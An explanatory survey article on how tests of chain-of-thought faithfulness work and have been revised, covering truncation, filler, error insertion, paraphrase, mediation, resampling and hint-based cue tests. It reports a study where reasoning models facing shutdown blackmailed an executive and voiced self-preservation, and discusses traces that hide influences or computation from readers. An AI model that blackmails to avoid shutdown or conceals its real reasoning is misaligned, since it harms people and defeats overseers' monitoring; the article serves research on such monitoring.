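# How Quickly Tests of Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Are Revised or Overturned

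## What it means for a reasoning trace to be faithful

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced a simple way to get one. They placed eight worked examples before the question, each showing its intermediate steps (Roger has 5 tennis balls, two cans of 3 make 6 more, 5 + 6 = 11), and large models followed the pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled. Developers later began to train models to reason this way without examples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, which the company had trained to write a long chain of thought before it responds. The training used reinforcement learning, a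 method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Such systems are called reasoning models or thinking models. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as further examples.

From the start, people read these traces as explanations. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", but said that fully characterising the computation behind an answer remained an open question. OpenAI wrote that the trace would let it "read the mind" of o1, "assuming it is faithful and legible". It gave users a model-written summary instead of the raw trace.

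Much work now rests on that assumption. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. It classified 21.7% of them as building a method or a safety argument that would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35. A physician who checks the steps in an unfaithful trace is not checking what produced the diagnosis. Anyone who reads traces to catch misconduct by a model faces the same problem.

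### Faithfulness, plausibility, correctness and completeness

The usual definition of faithfulness is older than chain-of-thought prompting. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) covers explanations of language-processing systems in general, including heat maps that mark the important words of an input. It defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. In one of its examples, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome in this case, because nothing about it would lead the judge to doubt it.

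Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that a test of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings or on how useful an explanation is. Human raters measure plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the system worked. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) erased single reasoning steps from models' weights and found that the steps whose loss changed the answer did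 not align well with the steps that human readers found plausible.

The other rule is that a test of faithfulness should not depend on whether the model's answer is right. A model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately, so a test has to work on wrong predictions as well as right ones. Correct steps are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Wei and colleagues read 50 traces that had ended in right answers and found all but two logically and mathematically correct, but this doesn't show whether the model used those steps to reach its answers.

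In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) split the statistical dependence of each step on the text before it into D₂, which runs through the earlier steps that logically support it, and a remainder, D₁. They took D₁/(D₁ + D₂) as the unfaithful share. Across mathematical questions and questions that chain several facts together, this share had only a weak or inconsistent relation to whether the answer was right. This result depends on the validity of the measure, but it is consistent with the definition.

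Completeness is harder to separate from faithfulness. A trace is complete if it mentions every factor that influenced the answer. No trace could meet that definition literally, and Barez and colleagues require only that a trace disclose the critical causes. They still make completeness one of four conditions of faithfulness. The others are causal relevance (altering a step alters the conclusion), causal dependence (the conclusion depends on the stated steps and not on something else) and soundness (the steps are good reasoning). They are not quite consistent about soundness. They say it is not strictly required, since a model may itself reason incorrectly, but then list it among conditions that are jointly necessary.

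Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, exclude completeness from the definition of faithfulness. They argue that a trace must leave things out because it compresses a computation spread across a whole network into prose, but what it does contain may still be faithful. Whether a trace that merely omits something counts as "unfaithful" depends on whether faithfulness requires completeness, so the two terms are worth keeping separate.

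A post-hoc rationalisation is a trace written to support an answer that was settled by other means. Although the trace appears before the answer, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that this order doesn't show that the trace caused the answer, which may be inevitable before the first step is written. They add a caveat, often dropped in later discussions, that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, as when a model that has already settled on an answer writes out its real grounds. Reasoning that does shape the answer can also be unfaithful, for instance if the useful information is carried by the choice of words rather than their meaning.

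All of these are matters of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that an explanation loses information because it is an approximation, so anyone who looks for a counterexample to its faithfulness will find one. They considered repeated refutations of this kind unproductive and called for graded criteria for deciding when an explanation is faithful enough to use. Many later tests still give a yes or no for each trace, and produce a graded score only by counting those results across many traces.

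### An illustrative question

The following question and trace are invented.

> A glass case holds four spiders and three beetles. How many legs are there in the case?
> (A) 28  (B) 42  (C) 50  (D) 56
>
> Step 1. A spider has eight legs, so four spiders have 32.
> Step 2. A beetle has six legs, so three beetles have 18.
> Step 3. 32 + 18 = 50, so the answer is C.

The trace is plausible and the answer is correct, but the trace would be unfaithful if the model had met a near-identical puzzle in training and would have picked C whatever it wrote. A reader couldn't tell this from the text. If the model had instead written that a beetle has eight legs, reached 56 and chosen D through that reasoning, the trace would be faithful but incorrect. A string such as "8888 666 > 50 > C" could be faithful and correct even if no reader found it convincing.

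To bring in completeness, put a hint in front of the question: "A professor thinks the answer is B." The wording follows a cue that Zaman and Srivastava use, in which the professor is from Stanford. Suppose the model now produces this, also invented:

> Step 1. A spider has six legs, so four spiders have 24.
> Step 2. A beetle has six legs, so three beetles have 18.
> Step 3. 24 + 18 = 42, so the answer is B.

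The trace does not mention the professor, so it is incomplete. The same text could have been produced in two ways. The hint may have settled the answer at once, with the six-legged spider added to make the sum come out at 42, which is post-hoc rationalisation. Or the hint may have pushed the model towards a wrong fact about spiders, and the arithmetic from that point on produced the answer.

### Three places to intervene

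Reading the trace more closely will not distinguish between those histories. The model's decision process is not directly observable, as Sun (2026) puts it in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so researchers rely on proxies that carry different assumptions. Anyone with a model's weights can inspect every number in it, but nobody has a general method for turning those numbers into a list of reasons. Some analyses give a partial view. Barez and colleagues describe one by Lindsey and co-workers of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" with features that do addition, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits as taught in school.

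In place of direct reading, a test changes something, works out what ought to follow if the trace is faithful, and compares. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on training models for self-consistency, write this down as a score. Take a factor that the trace presents as decisive, alter the prompt in that respect, and run the model again. Then

φ = 1[the trace explains the difference in behaviour] − 1,

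where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement inside it holds and 0 if it does not, so that φ is 0 for a consistent model and −1 for an inconsistent one. In the spider question, the first trace implies that swapping the spiders for ants should bring the total down to 42 and the answer to B. If the model still answers C, something is wrong with the trace as an explanation. If the answer does move to B, the trace has survived, but the memorised puzzle is not yet ruled out, because a model can recall one answer and work out the other. Consistency is what the experimenter observes, and faithfulness is an inference from it.

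Experimenters can intervene on the input, the written trace or the model itself. In the first case, they add a hint or edit the question, then check whether the trace reflects what changed the answer. In the second, they keep the question the same but cut, replace, corrupt or reword steps in the trace, then see whether the answer changes. In the third, they change the model's weights or its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. They may need to change the model because deleting "a spider has eight legs" from the trace does not delete it from the model, which can still use the fact when it answers. Tutek and colleagues therefore use the trace only to decide what to erase from the weights, then ask for the answer with no trace.

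These interventions do not all bear on the same property. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe a prompt P, a trace C and an answer A. In faithful reasoning, information runs from P through C to A, and unfaithful reasoning has a shortcut straight from P to A. They ask three things of a trace:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once one has the trace.
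- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer beyond what the trace already holds.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that disturbing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can have one of these properties without the others. The first spider trace is sufficient because any reader would pick C from it, but it is not necessary if the model had memorised the puzzle. Necessity separates reasoning from post-hoc rationalisation, and Jia and colleagues note that no transcript can establish it, because someone has to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes. Completeness fails when a hint changes the answer but does not appear in the trace. A test that adds a hint and one that corrupts a step can therefore give opposite results on the same trace even when both work correctly.

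### Revised, restricted and overturned

A test counts as revised when someone changes its procedure or scoring but keeps the underlying idea. The filler test, which replaces the trace with meaningless symbols, is an example. Lanham and colleagues used strings of dots up to the length of the longest trace and checked whether accuracy improved. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with a single "...", because they had earlier found that filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, and recorded whether the answer changed.

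The scoring method alone can affect the measured rate of faithfulness as much as the test procedure does. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer. A pattern matcher that looked for any mention of the hint classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful. The rate was 82.6% when a panel of language models backed the same matcher, and 69.7% with a judge model instructed to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

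A test counts as restricted when someone shows that it measures something narrower than its name suggests. Tutek and colleagues argue that this applies to every test that edits the written trace. They say such edits measure whether the answer follows the text in the model's context, which they call contextual faithfulness or self-consistency, and not whether that text matches what the parameters encode. If they are right, the published numbers are unchanged but support a narrower claim.

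"Overturned" is the strongest verdict. It applies when someone shows that a test does no better than chance against an independent standard, meaning traces whose faithfulness is known or has been labelled by another method. A poor result alone is not enough. Jia and colleagues checked one of their own metrics on questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. The metric measures how much the model's answer probabilities shift when its access to the trace is blocked. Qwen3-8B's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%, so the metric should have been higher for Qwen3-8B, but it was lower. This is serious evidence against the metric, but the comparison covers only two models, and the standard was itself a hint test scored by four judge models, so a defender of the metric could as easily blame the standard.

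## Altering the written reasoning: truncation, filler, inserted errors and paraphrase

In July 2023, Lanham and colleagues published four tests that change the reasoning trace but not the question. They designed each test to rule out one way a trace can be unfaithful, and did not treat a pass on any of them as conclusive. The truncation and error-insertion tests check for post-hoc reasoning, the filler test for useful computation that the trace does not show, and the paraphrase test for information encoded in the model's choice of words.

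Most experiments used a single model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which the AI company Anthropic had trained on human feedback to be a helpful assistant. It answered multiple-choice questions from eight existing collections, including school science (ARC), algebra word problems (AQuA) and logic questions from China's civil service exam (LogiQA). The researchers sampled 100 traces for each question and asked the model for a final answer after each one. The traces averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as a step.

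### How the four tests work

In the truncation test, the experimenter cuts the trace after each step and asks for the answer immediately, without letting the model write the missing steps. For the three-step spider trace, the experimenter asks with no steps, with step 1, with steps 1 and 2, and with the whole trace. If the model already answers C with no steps, the steps did not change its answer, and the researchers take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning.

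The score summarises how early the answer settles. Let m_k be the share of runs in which the answer after k of n steps matches the answer after the full trace, so that m_n = 1. Plot these shares against the fraction of the trace that the model has seen. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at 100%. If one joins the points with straight lines, as Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues did in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), then

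AOC = 1 − (1/n) · Σ (m_{k−1} + m_k)/2, summed over k = 1 to n.

Suppose a model writes 100 three-step traces for the spider question, and its answers match the final one in 40% of runs with no steps, 55% after one step, 95% after two and 100% after all three. (These figures are invented.) The averages of neighbouring points are 0.475, 0.75 and 0.975. Their mean is 0.73, so the AOC is 0.27. A model that had memorised the puzzle might match in 97%, 98%, 100% and 100% of runs, for an AOC of 0.01.

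A higher AOC means less post-hoc reasoning. No trace can reach 1, because the curve always ends at 100% and a blind guess among four options matches the final answer a quarter of the time. A model that guessed until the last step would score 0.63 on three-step traces and 0.69 on six-step ones. Lanham and colleagues calculated the AOC separately for each trace length, then weighted the results by how common each length was.

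In the error-insertion test, a language model rewrites one step of the reasoning to contain a mistake. The tested model keeps the earlier steps, continues from the mistake, and then answers. A changed answer counts as evidence that the model was using its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues used a version of the model without the assistant training to write the mistakes, and judged at least 80% of them plausible.

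One of their examples asks for 24% of 30%, which is 7.2%. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the model went on to reach 6%. That was not among the options, so the model chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. If the model had picked 7.2%, the test would have counted the trace as ignored, even though the model had followed the mistake to 6%. Multiple-choice options can hide the effect of a small error in this way.

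The 2023 form of the filler test replaces the trace with dots, and a rise in accuracy counts against faithfulness. The benefit of a trace might then come from the extra computation that a longer text allows, which the written steps need not describe. The later form records whether the answer changes, so it is close to truncating the whole trace. *CASE* (2026), a method for training models to write more faithful traces, still uses the later form.

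The paraphrase test rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. Truncation and error insertion, by contrast, destroy some of the meaning and should change the answer if the model relied on it. In the paraphrase test, a second model rewords the opening steps without seeing the question, so it cannot add help, and the tested model then continues the trace. If accuracy drops, the original wording must have carried something beyond its meaning. The researchers did not reword whole traces because the last steps almost always state the answer.

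| Test | Change to the trace | Does the model continue the trace? | Result that favours faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut after each step | No | The answer changes |
| Error insertion | A mistake in one step | Yes | The answer changes |
| Filler (2023 form) | Dots in place of all text | No | Accuracy does not rise |
| Paraphrase | Opening steps reworded | Yes | Accuracy does not fall |

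### Results, model size and early use

The filler and paraphrase tests produced no suspicious results. Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any of the eight collections, and accuracy after a paraphrase stayed close to the original. Results from truncation and error insertion varied widely. The table orders the collections by the model's accuracy without a reasoning trace.

| Collection | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | AOC, truncation | AOC, error insertion |
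|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC datasets. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, traces raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on them more than on every other dataset except AQuA. Inserted errors changed answers more often than truncation did on all eight datasets. This makes sense because an error can mislead the model, while truncation still lets it work out the remaining steps without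 writing them down.

Lanham and colleagues then tested whether model size matters, using models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they tested only complete truncation, comparing each model's answers with a full trace to its answers with none. On seven of the eight collections, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model did, and on six it changed its answer more often than a model of any other size. The researchers suspected that the smallest models could not yet use a trace. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, the answers with and without a trace agreed more often for larger models and for easier sums. They concluded that anyone who needs faithful explanations may have to choose a model that is less capable than the best available.

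In the same month, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used truncation and error insertion to compare three ways of prompting a model. In the first, the model wrote an ordinary trace. In the second, it broke the question into subquestions and answered them one after another in a single text. In the third, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question, and then combined the results. The researchers ran a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions. For each trace, they picked three steps at random, inserted a mistake into one step at a time and let the model rewrite the rest.

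| Way of prompting | Accuracy (%) | Answers changed by an error (%) | Truncation score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Subquestions in one text | 85.6 | 28.7 | 11.7 |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8 | 33.6 | 20.5 |

Radhakrishnan and colleagues concluded that decomposition makes reasoning more faithful but somewhat reduces accuracy. The evidence for greater faithfulness is uneven. Writing subquestions in one text made the model about three times as dependent on its reasoning by the error-insertion score, but made almost no difference by the truncation score. A chain of subquestions may simply pass errors along more reliably, because later questions often copy earlier answers. The researchers acknowledged that they had no access to the model's true reasoning and said that better tools could change their conclusions.

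### What the inference assumes

Truncation, error insertion and the later form of the filler test rely on the same inference. If the answer stays the same after the trace is altered, the model did not use the trace, so the trace probably does not explain the answer.

This assumes that the alteration removes the information from the model as well as from the text, and that it has no other effect, such as confusing the model with an unfamiliar kind of text. It also assumes that the model accepts the altered text as written, and that the answer is unlikely to stay the same for an unrelated reason, such as a habit of choosing option A. Finally, it assumes that a trace that made no difference to the answer is unfaithful. Lanham and colleagues did not make this last assumption. They accepted that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, and wrote only that "there is no strong reason to believe that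 such reasoning would be faithful".

They also pointed out that, without an independent way to see the model's reasoning, they could not say how much weight each test deserved or whether they had thought of every kind of failure. Critics have since disputed each assumption about what an unchanged answer means.

### A score that follows accuracy

In Lanham and colleagues' table of results, the truncation score almost always falls as accuracy rises. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that is right both with and without a trace gives the same answer each time. On ARC (Easy), the model was right 96% of the time in both conditions, so its two answers must agree in at least 92% of cases, regardless of how it used the trace.

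Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, reran the comparison that Lanham and colleagues had used to study model size. They used the same eight collections and tested three families of openly available models, Llama 2, FLAN-T5 with FLAN-UL2, and Pythia DPO. The raw score, which counts a case as unfaithful whenever the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, gave similar curves. In the Pythia family, the smallest and largest models looked less faithful than those in between, and the 1-billion-parameter model scored best.

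They suspected that the small models looked unfaithful because they preferred certain letters. A model that always picks A will pick A with or without a trace. To correct for this, they asked each question twice without a trace, shuffling the options in between, and measured how often the model chose the same letter. Call this share N. The corrected score is

normalised unfaithfulness = (share of answers that agree with and without a trace) / N.

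After this correction the Pythia curve became much flatter, because the small models' apparent unfaithfulness had mostly been a preference for certain answer letters. Bentham and colleagues could not check whether the same was true of Anthropic's small models, which were not public. In the Llama 2 family, larger models still looked less faithful after the correction, and the trend began below 7 billion parameters. On addition problems, the 13-billion model scored best for both two-digit and three-digit sums, but with only three Llama 2 sizes, this is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. The decline in dependence on traces among capable models was therefore replicated, but the turning point at 13 billion parameters was not general.

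The correction also revealed a close link between the score and accuracy. Across models and collections, accuracy accounted for 2.5% of the variation (R²) in the raw score and 74% in the normalised one. Bentham and colleagues argued that a measure of faithfulness should not be this easy to predict from accuracy, and they advised against using the rate of changed answers as one. They added that, if the score were right, capable models' actual reasoning would differ from their convincing traces whenever the models solved a task well.

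Some of that 74% probably comes from the correction itself. On four-option questions, a model that always answers A has an agreement of 1 and an N of 1, so its normalised score is 1. A model that solves every question also has an agreement of 1, but after a shuffle the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so N is about 0.25 and the normalised score is about 4. Dividing by N separates the two models, as intended, but it also raises the score as models become more accurate. The objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, though, because accuracy also limits how often answers can change in the raw score.

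The critique shows that the score cannot distinguish a model that ignores its trace from one that uses the trace but could answer without it. It does not show that capable models use their traces, and a model that can solve a question without writing anything may well ignore what it writes.

### Text the model would not have written

A language model rarely produces a row of dots or someone else's sentence in its reasoning, so an odd reaction to such text may be weak evidence of how it treats its own. Lanham and colleagues raised this possibility themselves when long strings of dots slightly lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, make a similar point about truncation, which can leave the model with incomplete or nonsensical text.

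Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the effect directly. They call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. Four openly available reasoning models played an email assistant that learns it is about to be shut down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The researchers collected traces that ended in blackmail and inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy edits, the researchers had the model generate possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

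The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, and those with certain meanings eliminated blackmail entirely. Results from a second scenario, about whistleblowing, showed the same pattern. An experimenter who had used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that the trace hardly mattered.

The contrast was weaker in the text immediately around the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5% of handwritten sentences and 11.4% of on-policy ones, but the two kinds changed its plan about equally often (64.7% and 67.4%). On maths problems, which are closer to what Lanham and colleagues used, the model ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of on-policy ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. On-policy sentences may also have an advantage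 unrelated to naturalness. One example, "However, that's speculative", responds to the idea just before it, while the handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could go anywhere.

Unfamiliar text can also make the reasoning look more important than it is. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can abstain from acting, disrupting the format of the reasoning was enough to change behaviour, so the raw rate of changed answers greatly overstated how much the model depended on what the reasoning said. Compared with a neutral filler baseline, the content still had a modest effect. An off-policy edit can therefore make a trace look unused because the model ignores the edit, or important because the edit disrupts the model, and the raw score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

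### Corrected errors and answers worked out again

If a tester changes step 2 of the spider trace to "A beetle has eight legs, so three beetles have 24," a capable model might continue, "Wait, beetles are insects and have six legs, so that is 18," and answer C. Because the answer has not changed, the error-insertion test counts the trace as ignored. But the model corrected the mistake and explained the correction, which is good evidence that it was using the trace.

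Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, saw GPT-4 do something like this when they gave it reasoning from an altered version of the problem. On the GSM8K maths problems, the model treated the altered steps as incorrect and then wrote correct ones, so it scored lower than the weaker ChatGPT. A low score on this kind of test can therefore come from a model that checks its work.

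The problem is more acute with reasoning models. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) alters such models' own traces in seven ways at fixed points, then lets each model continue. It treats a return to the right answer as evidence of robustness, whereas the error-insertion test treats the same return as evidence of unfaithfulness. Changes of style, as well as errors of meaning, could make recovery harder, so the objection about unfamiliar text applies here too.

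An experimenter who records only the final answer cannot tell whether the model corrected an inserted error openly or silently. Suppose the spider trace contains the mistaken 24, and the model continues "32 + 18 = 50, so the answer is C" without comment. The written steps no longer lead to the answer. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts contrary reasoning into the output of reasoning models, calls this a silent correction. It checks whether the reasoning, the answer or both change position, and whether the parts remain consistent. Silent corrections were more common on tasks where the model has to fix any local error to reach a conclusion. The study also found that a correct answer was neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning by its measure, so this kind of test may avoid some of the dependence on accuracy that Bentham and colleagues found.

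Even a model that does not notice an alteration can work out the answer again. After a cut at step 1, the spider trace still contains the spiders' 32 legs, and the model may count the beetles' legs and add them without writing anything. Reaching the same answer this way does not show whether the model relied on the full trace when it was available. Bentham and colleagues suggested that larger models may hold the content of their traces in their weights, and proposed editing those weights to test this. Tutek and colleagues later built a test on a similar idea.

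Recent work on filler gives evidence that models can do useful computation without writing it down. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), experiments by Greenblatt overturned the 2023 finding that filler does not help. Recent models from Google and Anthropic did better on questions that chain several facts together when they had irrelevant tokens (units of text) to process first, although nobody had trained them to use such tokens. With 300 tokens of counting, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions rose from 18% to 34%.

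The benefit of filler depends on the task and the kind of filler. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every kind of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic. On multiplication, Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of words such as animals or colours reduced it to almost zero. The study attributes some of these effects to a shift in the model's behaviour rather than hidden computation.

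These results do not discredit the 2023 form of the filler test. Lanham and colleagues asked whether filler improves accuracy and found that it did not for their model. The same procedure now gives a different result for newer models. The results are a bigger problem for the later form of the test, which relies on dots to remove the reasoning. A model that can compute while it processes dots may reach the same answer without the trace, even if it would have used the trace when given one. Filler is also a poor neutral baseline, because some kinds help the model and others disrupt it.

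### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

The simplest fix changes only the scoring. A model assigns a probability to each option before choosing one. Suppose it gives C a probability of 0.98 after the full spider trace and 0.60 after a row of dots. The answer is C both times, so a yes-or-no score shows no effect, while a continuous score shows a drop of 0.38. Zaman and Srivastava rescored all four tests this way, using a small Qwen model and four tasks. In every comparison, the continuous versions distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones better than the yes-or-no versions did. Many of the continuous versions still did no better than chance.

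Some of that improvement comes from breaking ties, because their comparison requires the faithful explanation to score strictly higher and two yes-or-no scores are often equal. But a continuous score also picks up partial dependence, and it reduces the problem of errors too small to change which option the model chooses. It does not correct for unfamiliar text, which can shift probabilities as easily as missing content can. It also does not detect when the model has worked out the answer again, because the probability may stay at 0.98 after the trace is removed.

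### Separating the question from the trace

Paul and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. Here the question is the cause, the trace is the intermediate variable and the answer is the outcome. X₀ is the original question and R₀ is its trace, while X₁ is an altered question and R₁ is its trace. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions, and people removed poor examples by hand. In one pair, X₀ asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and X₁ replaces Vulcan with Neptune.

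The researchers then mixed the two. Write Y₀₁ for the answer to question X₀ with trace R₁, and Y₁₀ for the answer to question X₁ with trace R₀. The scores are average differences in accuracy:

indirect effect = accuracy(Y₀₀) − accuracy(Y₀₁)

direct effect = accuracy(Y₀₀) − accuracy(Y₁₀).

A large indirect effect means the answer follows the trace, and a large direct effect means it follows the question. In the spider example, X₁ could replace the four spiders with four ants, so that R₁ ends in 42 legs. When the model is given the spider question with the ant trace, an answer of B follows the trace and an answer of C follows the question.

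The results varied widely across twelve models and three kinds of task. The table gives the effects for the two largest models, which used traces they had written themselves.

| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

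GPT-4 depended more than ChatGPT on its trace in two of the three tasks, which does not fit a simple rule that more capable models ignore their reasoning. Training also appeared to matter. With GPT-4's traces on the maths problems, the base Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 and a direct effect of 8.5. For the chat version, also trained on human feedback, the figures were 1.4 and 36.7. Llama-3-70B depended less on longer reasoning, with its indirect effect falling from 66.9 on two-step maths problems to 37.5 on six-step ones.

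Mediation improves on filler dots and truncated reasoning because R₁ is complete and coherent. It also measures the question's direct effect on the answer separately, while the older tests report only whether the answer changed. But R₁ belongs to another question, and a model can detect the mismatch, as GPT-4 did on the maths problems. The measured effects also depend on accuracy. On the causal understanding task, the smaller models performed almost at random, so their accuracy could not fall far whatever reasoning they were given.

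The choice of accuracy reflects Paul and colleagues' definition of faithful reasoning as reasoning that a model reliably uses to reach a correct answer. This definition departs from Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that faithfulness should not depend on correctness. Paul and colleagues state that their method does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

Jia and colleagues later measured direct and mediated dependence with a continuous score. They trained a model on arithmetic problems with a hint in the prompt, using ordinary reinforcement learning and four methods meant to route the answer through the trace. Compared with ordinary training, the four methods reduced the answer's direct dependence on the prompt, increased its dependence on the trace, and led to traces that mentioned the hint much more often. The agreement between these measures is encouraging, but the training was designed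 to produce it.

### Resampling from the model's own distribution

Resampling deals with unfamiliar text by having the tested model write the replacement. Macar and colleagues cut a trace just before one sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations begin with a sentence that means much the same as the original, and others begin with something different. The importance of sentence Sᵢ is

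importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(outcome | a different sentence in its place) ‖ p(outcome | Sᵢ kept) ],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. The result is a continuous score, and every word comes from the model.

A model can still restore what the experimenter has removed. If the experimenter deletes "a spider has eight legs" from step 1, the model may state it again in step 3. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before the content stops reappearing, and call this count resilience. They also calculate a stricter importance score, using only continuations in which nothing similar to Sᵢ appears later.

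The stricter score changed the findings in the blackmail scenario. All kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important by the simple score, but by the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. They were also the easiest to remove, and disappeared after one to four rounds. The paper suggests that these statements work more like post-hoc rationalisations, though a reader would probably have taken them for the model's motive.

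The stricter score has its own weakness, because it selects continuations by what happens after the change. If a continuation never returns to an idea, something other than the change may have redirected it and also affected the outcome. The method relies on a numerical similarity measure to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. It also takes a lot of computation, since 100 continuations per sentence means 5,000 for a 50-sentence trace. Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

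Resampling also cannot remove an idea that the model represents internally but does not write. It can show that a sentence changes the model's later behaviour, but Macar and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, because text can influence behaviour without describing the computation behind it. They therefore call their result suggestive and do not claim to settle whether self-preservation influences these models' behaviour.

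## Planting a cue and checking whether the trace admits it

In the blackmail scenario, nobody knew in advance what had influenced the models. A cue test avoids this problem by planting an influence. The experimenter asks a question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint towards one of the options. If the answer changes to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the experimenter can check whether the trace mentions it. Researchers call mentioning the hint verbalisation. They disagree about whether omitting the hint makes a trace unfaithful or only incomplete, but most use much the same procedure.

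### The first biasing contexts

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test in May 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used 13 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions, and biased the model in two main ways. In one, the user mentions which option they think is right and asks for the model's view. In the other, the prompt opens with worked examples whose options are reordered so that the right answer is always A. Nothing in the prompt draws attention to this pattern.

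When the bias pointed to a wrong option, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest contained other reasons for the option, much as the invented trace in the spider question reached 42 by counting six legs per spider.

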